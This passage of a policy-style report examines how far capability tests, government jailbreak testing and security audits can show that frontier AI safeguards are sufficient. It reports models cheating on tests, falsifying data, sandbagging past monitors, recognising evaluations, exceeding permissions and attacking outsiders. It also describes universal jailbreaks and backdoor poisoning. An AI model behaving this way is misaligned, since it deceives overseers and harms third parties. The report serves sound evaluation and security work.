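A model with low results, by contrast, needs less protection. In the invented example, a model that would lead to two attacks a year needs safeguards that stop half of them, and a model that would lead to one needs none. A credible finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability can therefore support the claim that modest safeguards are enough, even if nobody has tested them. This is sometimes called an "inability" argument, and in November 2024 UK AISI published a template for one about offensive cyber capabilities.

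OpenAI made this argument about biology. It gave Astra four tests related to designing new biological threats, and the model scored below the company's threshold on all of them. On a test of predicting how small changes would affect the function of a human protein, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, which would have required more protection, but should keep the safeguards for the lower "High" level.

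The argument depends on how often the test misses an ability the model has. Suppose a test reports low ability for 95% of models that lack the ability and for 5% of models that have it. A low result then has a likelihood ratio of 19, so a reader who was 50% confident that the model lacks the ability would become 95% confident. If poor testing raises the miss rate to 50%, the ratio drops to 1.9 and the reader's confidence would rise only to about 66%.

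Weak elicitation (too little effort to bring out what a model can do) is probably the most common cause of such mistakes. Refusals are one form of it, and stopping too early is another. The median successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who ended every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving.

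OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, meaning that a model's true ability could lie anywhere above its score. This makes a low result much less reassuring, but it hardly weakens a high one, since a model that has already done something dangerous can presumably do it again.

High results can be wrong too. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, which can make a model appear to have solved a problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on one cyber benchmark is inflated because the model had already been exposed to old vulnerabilities like those in the test. But a mistaken high result leads to more protection than the model needs, which is expensive and inconvenient for legitimate users, while a mistaken low result leads to too little protection.

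Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Partly because of this awareness, and partly because Apollo had so little time, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

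Apollo was measuring behaviour. In tests of ability, the equivalent worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform in ways that monitors designed to catch sandbagging missed. This does not show that Astra held back in the biology tests, where it had no such instruction, but it does mean that a monitor's failure to detect sandbagging is a poor reason to rule it out.

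Apollo had three days in total and could read Astra's reasoning for only two of them. UK AISI was also short of time when it examined how easily monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, and it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. The institute's supply-chain evaluation shows how further work can change results. The system card that OpenAI published on 3 September gave results from an early, less realistic version, in which Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. In the improved version, which the institute published 25 days later, the rate was 29.2%. With explicit limits on scope, there were only 2 cases in 500 runs of the early version, which might have seemed negligible. There were 4 in 49 runs of the later version, although the researchers had chosen those scenarios because they often led to attacks. The two versions differ in too many ways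 for a close comparison, but officials who had relied on the early figures would have been too optimistic.

A low result that is accurate when reported can also become wrong within months. On 29 September OpenAI updated Astra's system card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Tests of a model answering questions may not cover what it can do when it works continuously with new tools. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing selected data from the training of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. A government could accurately find that such a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a user could then restore that ability.

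A low result covers only what the testers looked for. OpenAI tested whether Astra would exceed its permissions during very difficult cyber exercises, again with the cyber safeguards off. It planted a vulnerable service near the real target as a shortcut. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. On this evidence Astra was much safer, but UK AISI's evaluation ranked the two models in the opposite order. The findings may both be correct, since a model may treat a planted service inside an exercise differently from a stranger's software project. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

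OpenAI's biology finding is more credible than many low results would be. The company used helpful-only versions of the model in most of the four tests, which keeps refusals from lowering the scores, and the three new tests used unpublished experimental data, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The finding is weaker on coverage, because the tests are stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI also says that the thresholds for the three new tests were difficult to set. It puts biology and chemistry in a single category and uses the biological tests as indicators for both, so its decision not to rate Astra Critical for chemical weapons rests largely on biological tests.

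## What government tests of the safeguards themselves have shown

Government bodies have also tested the safeguards on AI products by trying to get past them. In most published cases they succeeded, and the developers then fixed at least some of the weaknesses.

### The joint tests of 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described tests in which CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their products. The two institutes published very little about what they found. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both confirm that the work took place and direct readers to the companies' posts for details.

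CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites and computers for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so it could learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, but does not mention CAISI testing the fix.

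CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would stop them. The team found a way past those protections only after further analysis. After a shorter test, CAISI might have mistakenly reported that the product was safe from this attack.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI dealt with a different threat, users who want a model's help in causing biological harm. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. After each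 round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its policies. It does not say how long the repairs took or how many reports it fully resolved. The repeated rounds gave the institute chances to retest the repairs, but OpenAI does not say which ones the institute retested.

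Anthropic's account is less precise about numbers. Both institutes found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after deployment, but Anthropic gives no total, repair times or retest results. One jailbreak exposed a class of weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. Anthropic was apparently still responding to a more recent jailbreak when it published this account.

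UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the biosecurity work with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". Such a count is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low. Testers may find many flaws because the safeguards are poor, or because the testers are skilled and have plenty of time and access.

### How long the safeguards hold

The time needed to break safeguards is a more useful measure than the number of flaws found. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports how long the institute's experts needed to develop a reliable universal jailbreak. They succeeded against every system they had tested by the time of the report. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

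The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

This is real progress, but the ratio depends heavily on the first figure. The expert defeated the first system by using a weakness that was already public, whereas the second required a new technique. If nobody had published that weakness, the first test might have taken much longer, making the ratio smaller. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend.

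Safeguards differed greatly between developers. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes this mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they choose to protect most heavily. It does not name the companies, so buyers cannot find out which products to avoid.

Protection also varied within a single product. The institute found it much easier to get prohibited help on other subjects than on biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended. Even within one subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Safeguards on open-weight models were especially easy to defeat, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

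More capable models were not reliably better protected. The institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well they resisted attack, using data from a public competition to attack AI agents. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

The published results from 2026 mostly concern OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for hacking. In its April system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request the company supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI also reported that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside testers,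 but this doesn't establish that it would have withstood another attempt by UK AISI.

According to OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its next model, GPT-5.6, UK AISI attacked the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long hacking tasks, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

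These six hours are not directly comparable with the seven hours from the earlier biological test, so they do not show that safeguards have stopped improving. The tests covered different subjects and models, and cyber misuse may be harder to block because so much legitimate security work resembles it.

Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI names no government tester in that part of the system card. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, so the private teams' result did not mean that none were left to find. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the private teams had more limited access, and the jailbreaks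 OpenAI found may not have met the same criteria.

### What a failed attack is worth

One successful attack proves that the tested version had a weakness, but not that an ordinary criminal would have found it. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, it had information that customers lack, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A jailbreak also doesn't guarantee harm. UK AISI cautions that its measure records whether the model complies with a request, not whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

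A failed attack proves much less, because the next attempt might succeed. Statistics can put a limit on how often. Suppose that each attempt has the same probability p of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

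p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 5 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 45%. If the true rate were higher than that, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The bound falls to 14% after 20 failures in a row, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after about 3,000.

A low success rate can still be a serious problem when there are many attackers. Suppose 0.3% of attempts succeed. A testing team that makes 300 attempts has a 41% chance of finding nothing. Attackers who make 1,000 attempts between them have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

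The bound also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each of the four private organisations that tested Astra counts as one attempt, the bound is about 53%, so the result is compatible with roughly half of all similar teams finding a serious jailbreak. Counting every message they sent would give a far lower but misleading bound, because messages from one team are not independent. If an idea is wrong, three hundred variations on it may provide little more evidence than one attempt.

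Real attackers depart even further from the formula's assumptions because they learn from their failures and share what works. Learning makes their later attempts more likely to succeed. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next person to try it may have a success rate close to 100% until the developer blocks it. This is roughly what happened in UK AISI's 10-minute test, where the expert only had to find and apply a jailbreak that someone else had discovered. The practical questions for a developer are therefore how long it takes anyone in the world to find the first jailbreak and how quickly the company can respond.

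Automation makes it easier to attack a system many times. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI has begun to allow for persistent attackers in its own measurements. It tests Astra against automated opponents that adjust their approach after each reply, and when they are allowed n attempts, it counts the defence as successful only if all n fail. This measure is closer to what an attacker cares about than an average refusal rate is. But the test covers only the model, not the product's other safeguards, and the automated opponents may not try what a determined human would.

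Some differences between government tests and real attacks favour the defender. Testers who can see the company's policies and the monitor's reasoning but still fail provide better evidence that the safeguards work than outsiders who fail without that access. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts. By the end of the 2025 work, according to OpenAI, developing a universal attack on its biological safeguards required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. A malicious user who triggered as many would probably have been noticed and eventually banned.

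That last point is plausible but untested, because OpenAI had disabled bans during the tests. The institute could count the warnings an attack produced but could not see whether the company would have stopped the attacker in time. OpenAI's analysis of threats to Astra includes users who split harmful work across several accounts, which could make the warnings harder to connect.

### The case for testing without a verdict

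Developers and governments mostly justify this testing by the fixes it leads to. They hold that repeated attacks make a product safer even if nobody ever declares it safe. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the findings as a way to strengthen safeguards and help companies decide how to release their models. OpenAI argues that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before launch, and Anthropic reports that testers who know a system well find more complex weaknesses.

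There is good evidence that government testing has strengthened safeguards. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would presumably have remained longer if nobody had looked for them. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full set of biological safeguards substantially stronger after the 2025 work. UK AISI's own publication supports this in general terms, linking progress in preventing biological misuse to added layers of protection and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

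Later figures are consistent with this. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested both models' biological safeguards and found that Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol. However, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of government testing, since OpenAI also changed how it trained the model.

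Safeguards have some value even if an attacker eventually gets past them. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute argues that this delay gives society time to put beneficial applications to use, strengthen governance and become more resilient.

But fixing a known weakness doesn't show how many others remain. Before GPT-5.6's launch, OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark during an early round of testing, and on 0% after further work. OpenAI specifies that the 0% applies to "this attack", and UK AISI was finding others at the same time. In the document for the model's preview release, OpenAI says that it reproduces, blocks and retests each jailbreak that people report. This is sensible, but a successful retest mainly shows that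 OpenAI has blocked that jailbreak.

An outsider could learn more from the time needed to find each new jailbreak. If testers need 2 hours in the first round, 10 in the second and 50 in the third, the repairs are probably removing the weaknesses that are easiest to find. If they need 6, 5 and 7 hours, each repair may work but make little difference to the next attacker. OpenAI says attacks became harder towards the end of the biological tests, which resembles the first pattern. Its description of the GPT-5.6 tests is not detailed enough to tell which pattern they followed.

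### Do these tests amount to assurance?

Test results are clearly relevant to whether safeguards work, but they apply only to the version and the kind of misuse tested. Both limits matter a great deal when developers keep changing their filters and protect some subjects better than others. A strong result on biology would give little reason to trust a product's protections against hacking, and none to trust the developer's protection of the model weights.

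One strength of these tests is that the testers could read the reasoning of the system they were trying to defeat, which few outside inspectors in any industry can do. UK AISI is also extending the work to more developers, and its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, includes safeguard testing. The GPT-5.5 case exposes a gap in the arrangements. The institute found a serious weakness but could not check the final repair, and OpenAI launched the model. An accountant in the same position might have had to qualify or withhold their opinion, but the institute had no opinion to issue.

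The institutes found flaws that the developers had missed, which is strong evidence of their competence. Their independence is less clear. Testers who spend months helping a company strengthen its filters may find it harder to judge those filters severely, because they would partly be judging their own work. NIST describes CAISI's task as collaborating with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. That role suits finding and fixing flaws better than publishing an unfavourable verdict on one of those developers.

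Outsiders mostly lack a conclusion they can use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives measurements without naming products, while the companies name products but choose which measurements to publish. AISI lists 14 posts by its red team between February 2025 and November 2026. Two name particular models, in connection with how those models behave, but none of the titles or summaries gives a verdict on how well a named commercial product resists misuse. AISI has some of the groundwork for such a verdict. In 2025 it published principles for evaluating safeguards and an example of a safety case built on safeguard tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

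The most useful public statement may be the institute's expectation that more GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would turn up. It is more credible than praise would be because OpenAI published it in its own system card even though it was unflattering. A hospital or bank could plan its defences on the assumption that a skilled and persistent attacker will sometimes get the model's help.

A fuller conclusion could be short and reveal nothing dangerous. An institute could state that its experts spent 200 hours attacking the biological safeguards of a named model version, with a stated level of access, found two universal jailbreaks, and confirmed on a certain date that neither still worked. Readers could then judge how much confidence 200 hours of testing justified.

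## Why it is hard to show that security against serious cyberattacks is sufficient

Safeguard testers attack a product, but to find out whether thieves could take a developer's model weights, they would have to attack the company itself, including its staff, offices, data centres and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic describe no test of that kind in their 2025 accounts of working with CAISI and UK AISI. Even a thorough test could not show that a company's security is sufficient until someone decided which attackers it has to stop.

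### Sufficient against whom

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined five security levels by the class of attacker a system can stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. It catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and raiding a building, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It then drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system at that level should have, including all those required at lower levels.

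| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for handling weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
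| SL4 | Leading state groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. A developer therefore can't work out which level it needs from a list of hostile countries alone, because it also has to guess how badly one of them wants its model.

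The SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3, a company no longer assumes that all its employees can be trusted. Fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions may need approval from more than one person. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack it and gives them access to its designs and code.

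SL4 assumes that attackers hold many zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The company therefore can't rely on software at critical points and needs hardware to enforce its rules, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the system. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte per second, copying them all would take about 23 days of continuous traffic. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area where it does its calculations. In mid-2024, RAND judged this technology promising but not ready for production.

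RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the lower ones. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that some of the measures might take years, and that achieving all of them would probably require help from the national security community. *Securing AI Model Weights* gives little reason to think a company could reach SL5 quickly by spending more, since some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

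The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), plans for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on what developers must start early, such as secure buildings and new features in AI chips. A developer that ordered these only after it had a dangerous model would probably have to protect that model with its existing security.

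Experts disagree about how much security would be enough. Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every class of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Whether a developer that meets SL3 has done enough depends on which view is right, and inspecting that developer would not settle the dispute.

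RAND also cautions that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An inspector who finds that a company lacks several SL4 measures has good evidence that it falls short of SL4, but finding every measure in place shows only that the company meets what experts estimated in 2024 to be the minimum.

### What a rating for weights leaves out

A developer also has research insights to protect, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of insights could match a model's performance using roughly an eighth of the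 computing power otherwise needed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five further levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting insights against the same five classes of attacker. A company can keep its weights, which are a very large file, in a few places, but insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can give one away in a short conversation or a conference talk. The experts in the study rated getting insights through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or letting each person know only what their work requires. At ISL4 and ISL5 it could extend to limits on researchers' travel and communication, which many would presumably resent.

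A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on the scale for its weights and level 2 on the scale for its insights, so it could truthfully claim to have "reached SL4" while its most valuable research remained exposed.

An attacker might also change how a model behaves without stealing its weights. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model could, for example, add security flaws only when it recognises American government software. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this danger gets too little attention and that nobody has yet produced an equivalent of RAND's security levels for it.

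Some tampering doesn't require a break-in. Developers train models on text and code from the internet, where anyone can plant harmful material. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. This worked on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably much larger, so the number may not be exactly the same for them. But if it is close to 250, a company could guard its weights perfectly and still train a compromised model.

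The most alarming form of subversion is a model that schemes for a foreign power without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the abilities for this, and they concede that states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotage while AI matters so little to weapons. Theft therefore seems more pressing for now. Strict access controls help against both, but a government department shouldn't treat a rating for protection against theft as assurance that nobody has altered the model it uses.

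### What developers claim about themselves

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. State programmes were in scope only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so the standard did not cover a state that singled out Anthropic and devised a new attack for the purpose. For more capable models, the policy anticipated a higher standard that would cover theft by states.

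Claiming that security protects against "most attackers" is honest because readers can see the claim's limit, but it is still easy to misread. The claim may be true of most people who might try an attack, but the few it leaves out include those best able to steal a frontier model and then use it.

Other companies have promised less. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's first report, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reports that some developers have committed to protection against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

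The companies' statements from 2026 are modest. In December the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In ProtoThema's account, neither company claimed it could stop a determined state.

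SL3 is the level for defending against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, although news coverage of these assessments concentrated on Chinese hackers. A company at SL3 would have those threats under reasonable control, but one just below it might not, and readers can't tell from the phrase "at or just below" which companies meet the level.

The assessments may well be accurate, and they fit Anthropic's remark about needing more investment. But they reached the public through two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The published accounts leave out who made the assessments, when, and which systems they covered. A hospital could not rely on them to judge whether a developer's security is sufficient. The same week, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called for independent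 evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, but the purposes he gave were to assess models' capabilities and safeguards. That access would also need to explicitly cover protection against theft.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Certificates are the evidence a business customer is most likely to see. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and independent bodies certify that companies meet it.

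Both involve an outside checker, stated criteria and a written conclusion, which is more than most government testing of AI offers. But neither specifies a class of attacker that the company can stop. The company also decides which systems are in scope and, under ISO 27001, assesses its own risks and selects the controls to deal with them. A certificate might therefore cover the service that handles customers' data but not the research computers where staff train the next model.

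RAND's benchmarks rely on stricter standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which US defence contractors use to protect sensitive information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified data. But even demanding rules can be insufficient. RAND cites a US intelligence community estimate that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and infers that those sectors' requirements and resources are not enough to keep such states out consistently.

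Penetration tests are a more direct check of whether security is sufficient, because people try to break in. A typical test lasts days or weeks and covers an agreed set of systems. If the testers succeed, the company has a definite flaw to fix. A red-team exercise usually lasts longer and has a goal, such as reaching the weights. The team may trick employees or enter buildings as well as hack. At SL4, RAND also calls for repeated automated and manual attempts to extract the weights, and for people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

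Even a long exercise involves far less work than the attack it imitates. Ten testers working for three months do two and a half person-years of work, while a thousand attackers working for two years, which is within what Thiergart and colleagues plan for, do 2,000. If anything, this comparison understates the gap, because a state can reuse tools and access from earlier operations. Nevo adds that commercial testers cannot replicate some of the techniques that advanced states use, however long they have.

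Reviewers of a company's security architecture can find weaknesses without having to break in. They study where copies of the weights exist, who can read them, and what would still protect them if one layer failed. This can expose a weakness that no tester happened to try, such as a second copy on a less secure server, which would undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. But reviewers mostly see the system as the company understands it. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. That software would probably not have appeared on any diagram of LastPass's systems.

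The remaining evidence is that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though intruders had got into Microsoft's email systems. RAND, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both can be true if the leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights, but the developer would still have lost control of the model.

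### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a company is secure against some class of attacker. Testers then try to break in and fail. How much this should raise the reader's confidence depends on the test's detection rate, which is the probability that the testers would succeed if the company were insecure.

Let p be the reader's confidence before the test and d the detection rate, and assume for simplicity that the test never faults a secure company. Then

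confidence after a clean result = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If the test would expose an insecure company 30% of the time, an insecure company has a 70% chance of a clean result. A clean result should therefore raise the reader's confidence that the company is secure from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or about 59%. If the detection rate is 90%, confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The reader could receive an identical report in both cases.

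How confident a reader should be after a clean test result also depends on how confident they were before it. A reader who accepts RAND's view of SL5 might be only 10% confident that a company could stop a top-priority state operation. A clean result would raise that to 14% at the lower detection rate and to only 53% at the higher one, although a test with the higher rate would nearly settle a less ambitious claim.

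A single red-team exercise also has different detection rates for different attackers. The testers might find 90% of the weaknesses that would let a criminal group in, but 5% of those that only a leading intelligence service could use. If a reader began 50% confident that the company was secure against each attacker, finding no weaknesses would justify 91% confidence for the criminal group and 51% for the intelligence service. When a company announces that it "passed" a red-team exercise, readers can easily apply the 91% to the intelligence service as well.

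More tests help if each can find problems the others miss. Ten independent tests, each with a 30% chance of detecting that a company is insecure, would all miss it only about 3% of the time, so ten clean results would raise confidence that the company is secure from 50% to 97%. If all ten teams use the same methods and miss the same problems, ten clean results would raise it only to 59%, the same as one. The upper bound on a jailbreak's success rate after repeated failures also depends on whether the attempts are independent. Security firms recruit from the same pool and use many of the same tools, so the real figure is probably between 59% and 97%.

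The formula also applies when there are no known breaches. If an insecure developer had a 10% chance of suffering a theft that became public, years without a known theft would raise a reader's confidence that the developer is secure from 50% to about 53%.

### Why the detection rate stays unknown

Doctors can measure how often a test misses a disease by giving it to patients they already know to be ill. Doing the same for a security test would require a set of companies known to be insecure against the attacker in question. The organiser of a test can plant flaws in a system and count how many the testers find, but this only measures how well they find the kinds of flaw the organiser knows how to plant.

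The public record of past attacks can't show that security is sufficient, because it leaves out most of the relevant ones. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Researchers who estimated the danger from publicly known cases would therefore underestimate it and couldn't tell by how much.

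Tests can cover only part of the threat from insiders. Testers can take an ordinary employee's credentials and see what they can access, as RAND recommends. They can't threaten an engineer's family or spend five years placing a loyal candidate in the right job, yet RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes both extortion and the placing of candidates. Private companies can vet the people they hire, but they have less information and fewer powers than a government that grants security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. They also treat a developer's own AI models as possible insiders that might copy themselves out. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, which became less abstract in 2026 when agents left their test environments.

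A developer also depends on suppliers it doesn't control. Attackers can get in through chips, cloud services and third-party code, and at SL3 RAND recommends that a company monitor its whole supply chain, including air conditioners. A red team usually has permission to attack only the developer, so its test may have a detection rate close to zero for flaws in suppliers' products. The developer can ask a chip maker for stronger protection, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that hardware features take years to develop and that commercial makers of AI chips don't design against physical attacks.

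The attack methods that matter most at SL4 and SL5 are secret. Of RAND's 38 routes to stealing model weights, eight were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for state groups. A private team with the skills of a good criminal gang would be unlikely to test those eight. RAND also assumes that states have other methods that no outsider has thought of, because it found many past examples of methods that outsiders discovered only years or decades later. The experts' estimates reflect this ignorance, since they largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but differed much more about states.

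The detection rate is not low for every claim. For SL2, where the attackers are opportunists using common techniques, private testers probably know most of what the attackers know, so a clean result from a good team deserves a lot of weight. A clean result is weaker evidence of security against stronger attackers, and the attackers who would most want a frontier model are mostly the stronger ones.

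### Why sufficient security can become insufficient

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system can withstand, so a system can drop a level when attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same.

UK AISI's 2026 tests on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, give some idea of how quickly AI attackers are improving. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every run it finished. Anyone who had judged the network safe from AI attackers because Sol failed would have been wrong about Astra.

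A developer's real network should be harder to break into, especially because it has security staff and Zero Energy had none. The results are better evidence of how fast attackers' tools can change than of what would happen at OpenAI or Anthropic. But they suggest that the gaps between RAND's classes could shrink. A criminal group with an unprotected copy of such a model could attempt long intrusions that once needed a team of specialists, and run many at once. The model would help less with bribing an engineer or tampering with a shipment of chips, so the gaps would not close completely.

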